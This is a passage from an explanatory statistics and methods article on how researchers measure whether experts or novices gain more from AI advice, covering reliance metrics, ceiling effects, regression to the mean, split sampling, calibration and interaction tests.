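| Complementarity | No | Yes |

The two people differ only in how many questions they got right before they saw any advice, but almost any of these rows could support a claim about expertise. Judging by the gains, novices appear to benefit seven times as much from AI as experts do. Experts appear harder to persuade when we compare switch fractions, but they appear to go along with the AI more when we compare agreement fractions. In the last three rows, experts appear to rely on AI more appropriately.

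### Where the differences come from

The novice makes 160 mistakes alone, and the AI can correct 128 of them. The expert makes 60, and the AI can correct 48. The AI also contradicts more of the expert's right answers (68) than the novice's (48). If both accept half of the AI's corrections and give up a quarter of the right answers it contradicts, the novice gains 52 correct answers (64 − 12) and the expert gains 7 (24 − 17).

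Both people switch to the AI's answer in 50% of disagreements where the AI is right and 25% where it is wrong. The switch fraction is the average of these two rates, weighted by how often each case occurs. The AI is right in 73% of the novice's disagreements with it but only 41% of the expert's, so the novice's switch fraction is closer to 50% and the expert's is closer to 25%. The expert still has the higher agreement with the AI, because the expert's first answers already match the AI's on 284 questions, compared with 224 for the novice.

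Final-answer overreliance is especially misleading here. Of the 80 questions the AI gets wrong, the novice missed 32 and the expert 12 before seeing the advice. The advice then added 12 mistakes for the novice and 17 for the expert. So the expert abandoned more right answers after wrong advice, yet the expert's "overreliance" is 19 points lower than the novice's. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) avoids this by reporting three figures for the questions the AI gets wrong: accuracy before the advice, accuracy after it, and the change. By these measures, the novice falls from 60% to 45%, a loss of 15 points, and the expert from 85% to 64%, a loss of 21.

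Schemmer and colleagues show that a person with advice beats the AI if the number of right answers they keep against wrong advice exceeds the number of corrections they refuse. The expert keeps 51 right answers and refuses 24 corrections, while the novice keeps 36 and refuses 64, so only the expert beats the AI. The expert was already more accurate than the AI, so any gain was enough for complementarity, whereas the novice would have needed a gain of more than 20 points.

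### The same willingness to follow, with opposite effects

The novice's gain came partly from following a more accurate AI and partly from choosing when to follow it. This split is quite different for the expert.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| From following the AI as such | +8.6 points | −1.8 points |
| From choosing when to follow it | +4.4 points | +3.5 points |
| Accuracy gain | 13 points | 1.75 points |

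The two gains differ by 11.25 points, and more than 10 of those come from the first row. The AI is 20 points more accurate than the novice and 5 points less accurate than the expert, so the same readiness to switch to the AI's answer helps the novice and harms the expert. The small difference in the second row arises because the novice disagrees with the AI more often and so has more chances to choose, which isn't evidence that the novice judges advice better.

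The appropriate reliance level, as *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* defines it, also differs between the novice and the expert. A rational person who could always tell which answer was right would follow the AI in 73% of the novice's disagreements with it and 41% of the expert's. A switch fraction of 50% would therefore be too low for the novice and too high for the expert.

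Signal detection theory leads to the same conclusion without assuming perfect knowledge. Both people have a sensitivity of 0.67 and a bias of 0.34, which means they are somewhat reluctant to switch. At that sensitivity, the best bias is about −1.5 for the novice, who should accept nearly everything, and about 0.5 for the expert, who is more accurate than the AI. The same reluctance therefore lowers the novice's accuracy by more than 7 percentage points but the expert's by less than a tenth of a point, because the expert's bias is already close to the best value.

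Real people may behave rather like this pair. Berger and colleagues took five datasets in which the same people judged the same cases with and without advice, and sorted the participants into thirds by their accuracy without it. Their signal detection analysis showed no systematic differences between low and high performers, though one might expect low performers to benefit more from taking more advice. They take this as a sign that people don't use AI advice adaptively when they receive it directly.

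### How an explanation can seem to help only novices

Suppose an explanation raises RAIR by 10 percentage points in both groups and does not change RSR. Only the AI is right on 32% of the novice's questions and 12% of the expert's, so accuracy rises by 3.2 points for the novice and 1.2 for the expert. If the researcher looked only at accuracy, the explanation would seem to help novices more than twice as much as experts, although it changed both groups' behavior equally.

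Other equal changes produce other patterns.

| What the explanation does in both groups | Novice's accuracy | Expert's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raises acceptance of right advice by 10 points | +3.2 points | +1.2 points |
| Lowers acceptance of wrong advice by 10 points | +1.2 points | +1.7 points |
| Raises acceptance of all advice by 10 points | +2.0 points | −0.5 points |

An explanation that helps people resist bad advice seems to favor experts, because they have more correct answers that bad advice could change. An explanation that only makes people more compliant improves the novice's accuracy and reduces the expert's. A researcher could easily report that novices learned from the explanation and experts were misled by it, when neither group learned anything and both became more compliant by the same amount.

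The bottom row also depends on the AI's accuracy. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the same persuasion would add 3 points for the novice and half a point for the expert, and the apparent harm to experts would disappear. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* reanalyzes Bansal and colleagues' data and finds that participants' deference to the AI varied by up to nearly as much as their own judgment did. It concludes that a person's accuracy with AI reflects both, and should change with the AI's error rate.

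### Equal gains from unequal judgment

Differences in baseline accuracy can also hide a real difference in how people use advice. Suppose another expert, with the same 85% baseline, accepts 90% of the useful corrections (an RAIR of 0.90) and keeps 90% of the contradicted right answers (an RSR of 0.90). This expert gains 12% × 0.90 − 17% × 0.10, or 9.1 points. Another novice, with the usual 60% baseline, has an RAIR of 0.40 and an RSR of 0.69. This novice gains 32% × 0.40 − 12% × 0.31, also about 9.1 points.

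A comparison of accuracy gains would find no effect of expertise. But the expert tells right advice from wrong very well, with a sensitivity of about 2.6, while the novice barely does, with a sensitivity of about 0.2. The novice accepts 40% of right advice and 31% of wrong advice, and gains mostly because the AI is much more accurate than the novice. If each had switched just as often but indiscriminately, the novice's accuracy would have risen by 7.5 points and the expert's would have fallen by about 2, so judgment accounts for more than all of the expert's gain.

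A researcher could divide each gain by the largest gain possible. The expert achieves 9.1 of a possible 12 points, or 76%, and the novice 9.1 of 32, or 28%. This reveals the difference here, but it can also create a difference where none exists. The original novice and expert respond to advice identically but achieve 41% and 15% of their possible gains. This happens because the largest possible gain depends on how many mistakes a person can correct but not on how many right answers they can lose, and the expert has more right answers to lose.

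### Ceilings

A *ceiling effect* occurs when people start so close to the top of a scale that it can't show much improvement. An expert who starts at 85% can improve by at most 15 points, and a novice who starts at 60% can improve by at most 40. If people can only keep their own answer or take the AI's, these limits fall to 12 and 32 points.

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, 667 people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. The less able participants gained most, which the paper attributes partly to a ceiling on how much the more able ones could improve. The paper also estimates how often the AI would turn a person's right answer into a wrong one. The risk for each right answer did not depend on ability, but more able people face it more often because they have more right answers.

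Researchers often try to avoid ceiling effects by choosing difficult questions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) did this in three experiments, one with questions from the American law school admission test and two with visual reasoning puzzles. For the second puzzle experiment, the researchers drew partly on items that most earlier participants had got wrong. In that experiment and the one with admission test questions, they chose ten questions so that the AI was right on six.

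Harder questions give experts more room to improve, but they can also make the AI less accurate and therefore less helpful. If the AI's accuracy fell to 60% while the invented expert and novice kept the same baselines, RAIR and RSR, the novice would gain 6 points and the expert would lose 4. In practice, harder questions would also lower the expert's baseline, which would reduce that loss. The choice of questions can therefore change the size and direction of the apparent difference between the groups.

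### Points, errors and odds

Even without a ceiling effect, whether novices or experts appear to benefit more from AI advice depends on how improvement is measured. Suppose that with AI advice a novice's accuracy improves from 60% to 70% and an expert's from 90% to 95%. The novice gains more percentage points (10 versus 5), but the expert eliminates a larger share of errors (half versus a quarter).

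| | Novice, 60% to 70% | Expert, 90% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gain | 10 points | 5 points |
| Share of errors removed | 25% | 50% |
| Increase in log-odds | 0.44 | 0.75 |

The novice gains twice as many percentage points as the expert, but the expert eliminates twice the share of errors. The expert's gain is also larger in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, and they rise from 1.5 to 2.33 for the novice and from 9 to 19 for the expert. Statisticians often use log-odds for right/wrong answers because the scale has no upper or lower limit.

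Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) discusses memory experiments in which recall falls faster in one condition than in another. Researchers usually conclude that people forget faster in the first condition. But they want to know about the quality of the stored information, and they observe only the probability of a correct response. Loftus drew several curves relating the two, and in every curve the probability rose steadily with quality. Depending on the curve, the same data meant that information was lost faster in the first condition, faster in the second, or equally fast in both.

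Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, borrow an example from Loftus in which the same increase in speed saves different amounts of time. On a 100 km trip, driving at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, while driving at 70 instead of 60 saves only about 14. They regard floor and ceiling effects as one symptom of this wider problem, which can also arise in the middle of a scale.

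The same problem affects accuracy as a measure of skill. If accuracy reflects skill only indirectly, we cannot tell without further assumptions whether going from 60% to 70% accuracy requires a larger increase in skill than going from 90% to 95%.

An interaction is *removable* if some change of scale makes it disappear. This is often possible when one group gains more than the other, but not when one gains and the other loses, because a rescaling that preserves the order of scores can't turn a loss into a gain. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) illustrates this with a treatment that, on average, is good for men and bad for women. It also warns against choosing a scale nobody can interpret just to remove an interaction.

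When AI helps novices and harms experts, its effect on accuracy really differs between the groups, whatever scale is used. But the groups may still have responded to the explanation in the same way. The purely persuasive explanation changed both groups' behavior equally, yet it raised novices' accuracy by 2.0 points and lowered experts' by 0.5.

Rohrer and Arslan's *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* shows that different scales can give opposite but correct answers about which group benefits more. In its simulated data, a company offers mentoring to keep employees from quitting. Mentoring reduces quitting from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers. On-site workers benefit more in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but remote workers benefit more in relative terms (a reduction of 76% against 30%) and in log-odds.

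Psychologists tend to interpret the log-odds that their statistical software reports, while many economists and sociologists prefer probabilities. Rohrer and Arslan argue that researchers should choose the scale that fits their research question, and report results on all the scales they can justify.

Changing the scale does not solve the problem of unequal baselines. The original novice improves from 60% to 73%, which removes 32.5% of errors and adds 0.59 to the log-odds. The original expert improves from 85% to 86.75%, which removes 12% of errors and adds 0.14. The novice gains more in percentage points, share of errors removed and log-odds, although both treat advice identically. Log-odds adjust for a person's starting accuracy, but not for whether the AI is more accurate than that person.

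This complicates one finding in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, which measured ability on the log-odds scale. People's abilities varied much less with AI than without it, with the variance falling by almost 60%, from 1.39 to 0.58. The invented pair's log-odds are 1.33 apart without advice and 0.88 apart with it, a similar fall in variance of 56%. The resemblance is partly a coincidence, since the paper's participants talked with the AI instead of receiving fixed advice. But the invented pair shows that AI can narrow a skill gap this much without weaker people being any better at using it.

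### Different people get different questions wrong

RAIR and RSR avoid some of these problems because each counts only the disagreements in which the response it measures is possible. Comparing these ratios instead of the gains would have given the right answer in every example so far. The ratios are less reliable in real data because experts and novices don't make mistakes on the same questions.

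Experts get most easy questions right, so most of their mistakes are on hard ones. An expert may find it harder to see that the AI's correction is right on a hard question, however good the explanation is. Suppose the questions have two levels of difficulty and the useful corrections divide as follows.

| Useful corrections accepted | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 48 of 80 (60%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
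| Hard questions | 16 of 48 (33%) | 15 of 36 (42%) |
| All questions (RAIR) | 64 of 128 (50%) | 24 of 48 (50%) |

The expert accepts correct advice more often than the novice on both easy and hard questions, but their overall RAIR is the same because three quarters of the expert's opportunities are on hard questions. If the expert had accepted corrections at the novice's rates, 60% on easy questions and 33% on hard ones, the expert's RAIR would have been only 0.40, and a researcher might have concluded that experts are stubborn.

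RSR has a similar problem because some of the right answers it counts are lucky guesses. A simplified model assumes that people either know the answer to a yes/no question or guess and are right half the time. The novice must then know 20% of the answers to reach 60% accuracy, and the expert must know 70% to reach 85%. Of the novice's 48 right answers that the AI contradicts, 16 would come from knowledge and 32 from lucky guesses. Of the expert's 68, 56 would come from knowledge and 12 from lucky guesses.

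Keeping a lucky guess doesn't show much judgment. A novice with an RSR of 0.75 who never gives up a known answer abandons 12 of the 32 lucky guesses. An expert who also kept every known answer and abandoned the same share of lucky guesses would have an RSR of about 0.93. An expert with an RSR of 0.75 gives up 17 right answers, at least 5 of which the expert knew. Equal RSR values can therefore hide worse judgment by the expert, just as equal RAIR values can hide better judgment.

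Short experiments can also leave RAIR undefined for participants who make no mistakes that the AI could correct. On 16 questions like these, that would be about 13% of experts and about 0.2% of novices. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* reports each ratio only for participants who had at least one opportunity. This avoids inventing scores but tends to exclude the most accurate experts from the comparison. Substituting 50%, as Casolin and colleagues did in their bird experiment, keeps these experts but gives them a score that isn't based on their behavior.

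If every participant answers the same questions, researchers can reduce the problem by comparing experts and novices who made the same mistake and received the same correction. The two groups may still have made that mistake for different reasons, since an expert who gets an easy question wrong may have misread it, while a novice may not have known the answer. The more the groups differ in skill, the fewer shared mistakes there are to compare.

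### When people and the AI make the same mistakes

The invented examples so far assume that people's errors are independent of the AI's, but real errors often aren't, because some cases are hard for everyone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared an AI that was right 65.3% of the time with groups of three people whose most common answer was right 62.5% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the people would have been right and the AI wrong on about 22% of the items. The actual figure was 12.7%. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that people's forecasting errors correlate with those of language models, strongly in one dataset and modestly in another. Prompting the models to reason differently from people mostly failed to change this.

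On other tasks, people and AI make fewer of the same mistakes. In one dataset in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), they shared almost none. The AI caught technical threats that people missed, such as suspicious links disguised as educational resources.

If the person's and the AI's accuracies stay the same, each extra mistake they share removes one question that only the AI gets right and one that only the person gets right. The person has one less chance to be corrected by the AI and one less chance to be misled by it. With an RAIR of 0.50 and an RSR of 0.75, each extra shared mistake reduces the number of correct final answers by an average of 0.25, for both the novice and the expert. The table shows how much the overlap in mistakes could matter at these rates.

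| Overlap with the AI's 80 mistakes | Novice's gain | Expert's gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 points | 2.5 points |
| What independent errors produce | 13 points | 1.75 points |
| As much as possible | 10 points | −1.25 points |

The novice gains substantially in every row. The expert gains little, if anything, depending on how many mistakes the expert and the AI share. In the bottom row, the AI also makes all 60 of the expert's mistakes, so it can't correct any of them, and following it can only lower the expert's accuracy.

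Experts may well share a larger proportion of their mistakes with the AI than novices do. If experts fail mainly on ambiguous cases, the AI is likely to fail on many of them too, whereas novices also make simple mistakes that the AI would not. The opposite is possible if experts know something that the AI has no access to, such as how a patient looked in person. Researchers can check by counting, for each group, how many questions only the person, only the AI, both, or neither answered correctly before the person saw any advice.

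Such a count may also show that the "experts" are less accurate than the AI. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared an AI with the majority vote of 48 senior experts on 89 research pitches in management. Both were right on 24, only the AI on 32, only the experts on 13, and neither on 20. Their errors were almost exactly independent. The experts' vote was right on 42% of the pitches and the AI on 63%. When only one was right, it was the AI in 71% of cases, nearly the same share as for the invented novice. Each of these experts would probably gain a lot from following the AI's advice, as novices do on other tasks.

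### Why the larger gain still matters

A larger gain for novices matters in practice even if it results only from their lower baseline accuracy. With advice, the invented novice answers 52 more questions correctly, and the expert only 7 more. If a clinic can afford the AI for only one of them, and all mistakes are equally serious, the novice should get it.

Differences in how much groups gain from AI matter to employers and governments concerned about inequality, whether or not the groups use the AI differently. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a field study of 5,172 customer-support agents, whose productivity rose by 15% on average with an AI assistant. Most of the benefit went to less experienced and less skilled workers. Individual workers also gained more on relatively rare tasks, where they had less practice. *Does generative AI narrow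 education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found in a randomized experiment that AI improved the work of less educated participants more than that of highly educated participants, in both content and writing. This narrowed the gap between the groups but did not close it.

Percentage points suit such decisions because they correspond to the number of extra right answers. But a hospital that wants to know how much safer its best specialists have become may care more about the share of their remaining errors that AI removes.

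The cause of the difference matters to designers of explanations. If novices gain more only because they make more mistakes that the AI can correct, there is no reason to show them a different explanation from the one experts see. Knowing the cause also helps predict what will happen when conditions change. If training raised the novice's baseline accuracy to 85%, the gain from AI advice would fall from 13 points to 1.75 points, even though the novice responded to right and wrong advice exactly as before.

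## Testing for a real difference between experts and novices

Researchers often have only a short test to sort people by skill, and scores on a short test are partly luck. If they use the same answers to classify people as novices and to measure how much those people gain from AI, luck alone can make novices appear to benefit more.

### Regression to the mean

Suppose everyone in an experiment has a true accuracy of 70%, meaning the share they would get right over thousands of questions. They answer 20 questions without AI, and their scores vary by luck. If the researcher splits them at the middle score, the lower half averages about 62% and the upper half about 78%. Everyone then answers 20 new questions of the same difficulty. Both halves are now equally likely to be lucky, so both average about 70%. The lower half seems to have gained 8 points and the upper half seems to have lost 8.

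Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. If people have AI on the second set of questions, the change in their scores includes both this regression and any real effect of the AI.

| | First 20 questions, alone | Next 20, AI has no effect | Next 20, AI adds 5 points for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half | 62% | 70% (+8) | 75% (+13) |
| Upper half | 78% | 70% (−8) | 75% (−3) |

In the last column, AI helps everyone equally, but a researcher would probably report that it helps weak participants and harms strong ones.

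Real participants differ in skill, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose true accuracy averages 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points. On 20 questions, luck adds about as much variation as skill does, so about half of anyone's distance from the average is luck. People who score 50% would average about 60% on a retest. The lower-scoring half would average about 59% at first and 64% on the retest, an apparent gain of almost 6 points. With 200 questions, the apparent gain would be less than a point.

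The problem arises when researchers use the same scores to sort people into groups and as the baseline for measuring their gains. They can avoid it by grouping people in advance by job title, training or education. Chance still affects each group's average, but it is as likely to favor experts as novices, and ordinary significance tests account for this variation.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* avoids the problem in this way. It grouped participants by education and compared people who had an AI assistant with others who did not. Without AI, 49.5% of less educated participants found the root cause of the problem in the task, and with AI 84.1% did. For more educated participants, the figures were 64.7% and 88.1%. The less educated group's gain was 11.2 points larger, which is statistically significant, and regression to the mean can't explain it. (The choice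 of scale still matters, since AI removed about two thirds of the failures in both groups.)

### The same luck in two-stage experiments

In a two-stage experiment, people revise their answers to the same questions instead of answering new ones, so bad luck in the first stage leaves them with more mistakes for the AI to correct and fewer right answers to lose.

Suppose again that everyone has a true accuracy of 70% and gets advice that is right 80% of the time. Everyone responds to the advice as the invented novice and expert do, with a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of 0.50 and a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 0.75. The average gain is 8.5 points. But the half who scored lower before seeing the advice gain about 12 points and the half who scored higher gain about 5, although both halves have the same skill and use advice in the same way. If the researcher sorted these people by their answers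 to different questions, both halves would gain 8.5 points.

This problem mostly doesn't affect RAIR and RSR because they are rates, and an unlucky first score changes the number of answers used to calculate each rate more than it changes the rate itself. The problem returns if researchers group people by their *final* accuracy. He and colleagues compared the top and bottom quarters of their participants by accuracy with advice on six logic questions. On those questions, the top quarter had an RAIR of 0.64 and an RSR of 0.76, while the bottom quarter had 0.21 and 0.18. But accepting a correction or keeping a right answer also raises a person's final accuracy, so people who handled the advice well were likely to end up in the top quarter, whatever their skill at logic.

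The same experiment may contain a clear case of regression to the mean. After the first six questions, He and colleagues asked people to guess how many they had got right. People with lucky scores tend to guess too low, and people with unlucky scores too high. In the groups that received a tutorial, 87 people had misjudged their scores. The tutorial showed them the right answers and explained their mistakes before they answered six more questions.

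| | Accuracy with advice | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had guessed too low (37 people) | 73% → 55% | 0.68 → 0.45 | 0.72 → 0.30 |
| Had guessed too high (50 people) | 46% → 51% | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.29 → 0.52 |

He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial helped people who had overestimated themselves. They think it may have made those who had underestimated themselves overconfident, or made them less willing to rely on the AI by showing them one of its mistakes. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern even if the tutorial did nothing. The two groups began 27 points apart and ended 4 points apart, as one would expect if most of the original gap was luck. Across all participants, accuracy over the 12 questions had a standard deviation of 16 points, and luck alone would produce about 14 if the questions were equally hard. Half of the participants had no tutorial, so a simple check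 is to sort them the same way and see whether their scores converged as much.

### Split sampling

Researchers can study skill without this problem by measuring each person's baseline on one set of cases and their benefit from AI on another, a method called *split sampling*. Luck on the first set is then unrelated to luck on the second.

Yu and colleagues used it to find out which radiologists benefit from AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment that produced their data. Radiologists estimated the probability of various findings on chest X-rays, with and without the AI's estimates. A radiologist's error was the distance, on a scale of 0 to 100, between their estimate and the average of five specialists' estimates. The benefit from AI was the reduction in that error.

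Yu and colleagues measured each radiologist's skill on all the unaided cases but one, used the omitted case to measure the benefit of AI, and repeated this for every case. They did this because setting aside half of the cases to measure skill would have wasted data. Some radiologists had read the same X-rays with and without AI, at least two weeks apart. For the rest, Yu and colleagues compared the error on the omitted case with the radiologist's average error on separate cases read with AI.

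For comparison, a naive analysis of 140 radiologists used the same cases to measure both skill and benefit, and gave a coefficient of 0.357 (p < 0.001). Each extra point of unaided error seemed to add about a third of a point of benefit, so weaker radiologists seemed to gain more. AI also seemed to raise error by 1.15 points among radiologists in the most accurate of five bands. Under split sampling, that increase shrank to 0.25 points, which is compatible with zero, and the overall relationship between skill and benefit was no longer significant. When the 15 findings were tested separately, the relationship was significant for 3, but for none after correction for multiple testing.

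Split sampling leaves a smaller, opposite problem, which statisticians call *attenuation*: a real relationship looks weaker than it is because measured skill is partly luck. If half of the variation in measured skill is luck, the estimated slope is half its true size. Yu and colleagues estimated how much of the variation reflected real differences between radiologists and scaled the slope up accordingly. This correction also scales up the uncertainty, so it can't make an unclear result clear.

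Credentials predicted who would benefit from AI no better than measured skill did. Yu and colleagues tested years of experience, specialization in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools, and none of them predicted benefit. When they combined the three to predict who would benefit more, error fell by 0.07 points with AI in the group predicted to benefit more and by 0.09 in the other group. Yet radiologists did seem to differ in how much they benefited. When Yu and colleagues sorted them by the benefit itself, after adjusting for luck, error fell by 0.47 points in one half and rose by 0.36 in the other. The quality of the advice mattered far more. When the AI was off by less than 20 points, it reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 on average, and when it was off by more than 80, it increased their error by almost 17.

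These null results don't prove that skill is irrelevant, because the average benefit was close to zero and there was little for any characteristic to predict. Agarwal and colleagues also found no average improvement in diagnostic quality, although the AI was more accurate than almost two thirds of the radiologists. The radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight and treated them as independent of their own, even though the two overlapped.

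### Knowing how good you are

Skill may matter in combination with something else. A novice who knows they are often wrong has good reason to take advice, and an equally weak novice who feels sure does not see one. *Calibration* is the match between people's confidence and their accuracy. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC’s of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, which *Management Science* published in 2026, define it as:

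**calibration = −|average confidence − accuracy|**

The best possible score is 0. The hypothetical novice, who answers 60% of the questions correctly, would score 0 if their average confidence were 60% and −20 points if it were 80%.

Caplin and colleagues showed 732 people 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. Two thirds of the participants saw an AI's estimate on half of the photographs, and the rest never saw one. Everyone judged the other 80 photographs alone, and those judgments were used to measure accuracy and calibration. The experiment therefore used split sampling, and it had a comparison group that would show the same regression to the mean.

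AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. People whose baseline accuracy was one standard deviation higher gained 2.2 points less, and people whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 1.35 points more. Participants with low accuracy and good calibration gained the most, nearly 10 points. About 80% of participants were overconfident under the definition of calibration, so for them, being better calibrated at a given accuracy means being less confident. However, less confident people did relatively worse when the AI was wrong, while more confident people did relatively worse when it was right.

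Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, applied the same measures to the radiologists, this time with all 227 in the public dataset. Martin is also a coauthor of the photograph study. Martin counted a radiologist's assessment as accurate if its probability fell on the same side of 50% as the specialists'. As Yu and colleagues had done, Martin measured accuracy and calibration on all of a radiologist's cases except the one used to measure the benefit. The coefficients are in percentage points of extra gain for each standard deviation.

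| Included in the model | Accuracy | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | −0.339 (p = 0.052) | |
| Calibration only | | −0.009 (p = 0.96) |
| Both | −0.685 (p = 0.005) | +0.493 (p = 0.026) |

Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, the less accurate gained more, and among equally accurate ones, the better calibrated gained more. Each pattern is hard to see alone because more accurate radiologists also tend to be better calibrated, so the two effects nearly cancel out. The coefficients imply a correlation of about 0.7 between accuracy and calibration, which is expected because accuracy is part of the formula for calibration.

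These effects are small in absolute terms, but so was the average benefit, an increase in accuracy from 90.1% to 90.6%. The calibration result is also fragile. It stays positive in every version of the analysis that uses Martin's main measure, but loses statistical significance in several, including one that uses only 140 of the radiologists. Two other ways of scoring confidence give results in the same direction, but neither is significant. Martin did not preregister the analysis and presents the results as associations, so they don't show that improving a radiologist's calibration would help.

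*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) tested something closer to that by trying to improve people's calibration. When participants disagreed with the AI, those who received this help were more likely to follow whichever of the two was more confident. They ended up more accurate than the AI, which was right 75% of the time, while participants without the help did not. But the participants who received help were already right 78% of the time before they saw any advice, so better use of the advice does not fully explain their final accuracy.

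In the photograph and X-ray experiments, people saw the AI's predictions as percentages, without any explanation. These experiments are the best evidence so far on whether skill predicts how much people benefit from AI advice, but they can't show whether experts and novices respond differently to an explanation.

### The interaction test

To test whether explanations affect experts and novices differently, a researcher should randomly assign people within each group to see the AI's answer either alone or with an explanation. Suppose the explanation raises novices' accuracy by 8 points and experts' by 4. The evidence that expertise moderates the explanation's effect is the 4-point difference between those two gains, together with its uncertainty. Statisticians call this difference a *group-by-condition interaction*.

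The best way to estimate it is usually a *trial-level model*, which uses every individual answer instead of one average per person:

**log-odds of a right final answer = constant + expert + explanation + (expert × explanation) + person + question**

The "expert" term is the difference between experts and novices when both see only the answer, and the "explanation" term is the effect of the explanation on novices. The term to test is the one in brackets, which applies only to experts who see an explanation and measures how much larger or smaller the explanation's effect is for them than for novices.

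The last two terms allow for some people being better than others and some questions being easier. Without them, the model would treat 16 answers from one person as if they came from 16 different people, which would usually make the result look more certain than it is. Differences between questions can be large. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues found almost no variation between participants beyond chance, but a great deal between cars. The odds of a right answer were about 2.5 times as high for a car one standard deviation easier than average as for an average car. With only 16 cars, a couple of unusual ones could affect the results. If there are enough data, the model should also let the effect of the explanation vary from question to question, because some explanations will be better than others.

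An interaction in accuracy can still come entirely from unequal baselines, and with right/wrong outcomes it can depend on whether the model uses log-odds or percentage points. To test whether the groups judge advice differently, researchers can model whether people switch their answers after seeing the AI's advice. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) modeled switching only in cases where the AI contradicted the person's first answer. Its model included interactions to test for moderation and allowed for differences between people and between tasks.

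In a model of switching, the effect of the advice being right measures discrimination, or how much more often people switch to right advice than to wrong advice. In a *probit* model, which uses the normal curve in place of log-odds, this effect is exactly the d′ of signal detection theory. The two-way interaction between explanation and correct advice then measures whether an explanation improves discrimination, and the three-way interaction that adds expertise measures whether it does so more for experts than for novices.

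Even a clear interaction between expertise and explanations would not prove that expertise causes the difference between the groups. Researchers can randomly assign explanations but not expertise, and a sample of doctors differs from a sample of online workers in age, pay and motivation as well as in medical knowledge.

### Why interactions are hard to detect

The interaction is the difference between the explanation effect in experts and the effect in novices, so it carries the uncertainty of both estimates. With equal numbers of people in all four combinations of group and condition, its standard error is twice that of the average explanation effect. A researcher therefore needs four times as many people to detect an interaction as large as the average effect, and sixteen times as many to detect one half as large.

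Mishra and colleagues estimated that with 240 participants they could reliably detect an average effect of 3.7 points and an interaction of 5.9 points. The second figure looks a little optimistic, since doubling the standard error would make it 7.4. Most explanation effects are smaller than that.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* tested whether an explanation had a different effect when the AI's prediction was right than when it was wrong, using 206 pairs of answers from 27 people. The estimated odds ratio was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 1.86. The sample was too small to rule out the explanation being much less helpful, or much more helpful, when the AI was right than when it was wrong, so the paper rightly advises caution about the null result.

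*Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis*, a tutorial for medical researchers, notes that some trials use a significance threshold of 10% instead of the usual 5% because interaction tests have so little power. It adds that researchers should agree on the threshold in advance. Reporting the interaction with its confidence interval would be more useful, because readers could see which differences the data rule out.

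### Significant in one group only

Researchers often test each group separately instead of testing the interaction. If the effect is significant among novices but not among experts, they conclude that the explanation helps only novices. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this type of inference very common but incorrect.

Suppose the effects of 8 points for novices and 4 for experts each have a standard error of 3 points. The novices' effect is significant (p = 0.008) and the experts' is not (p = 0.18). But the difference of 4 points has a standard error of 4.2, and chance would produce a difference that large about a third of the time (p = 0.35). The data are compatible with equal effects, and even with a somewhat larger effect for experts.

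The two p-values can be further apart than most people expect without the effects differing significantly. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares p = 0.005, which most researchers consider strong evidence, with p = 0.2, which they usually treat as no evidence. The first effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero and the second is 1.3. If they come from two identical experiments, the difference between them is only about 1.1 times its own standard error, far from significant.

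Vanhove (2014), in *Assessing differences of significance*, describes the mistake in the same kind of design, with two groups that each contain a control and an experimental condition. The mistake is especially easy to make with experts and novices because the groups are rarely the same size. If a study recruits 200 online workers and 20 doctors, an effect of the same size could easily be significant for the workers and not for the doctors. A test of whether the groups differ overall, like the one *AI Knows Best?* (2025) used to compare experienced tutors with online participants, doesn't by itself show whether an explanation affected them differently.

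In the bird experiment in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin and colleagues classed participants as high-ability if their first answers were at least as accurate as the AI's, and as low-ability otherwise. They then analyzed the two groups separately. Among high-ability participants, explanations containing similar pictures led to a higher RAIR than explanations that only marked parts of the photograph, with a 90% confidence interval for the difference of 1.6 to 28.6 points. They found no such effect among low-ability participants and concluded that explanation style made a difference only in the high-ability group. But the separate analyses don't test whether the effect differed between the groups, and the interval is wide enough that the low-ability group could have had a similar effect.

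Casolin and colleagues also found that low-ability participants improved in all four conditions, while high-ability participants improved only when they saw no explanation, and then only weakly. The study used the same 12 photographs to group participants by ability and to measure their improvement, so some of this difference would have appeared by chance.

### Too few mistakes to measure

Good experts make so few mistakes that their RAIR is often undefined or unstable. Suppose the AI is right on 8 of 16 questions, as in the hotel-review experiment. The table shows how many of those 8 questions people with the same baselines as the invented pair would initially get wrong.

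| Initial mistakes on the 8 questions | Novices (60% accurate) | Experts (85% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| None, so RAIR is undefined | 2% | 27% |
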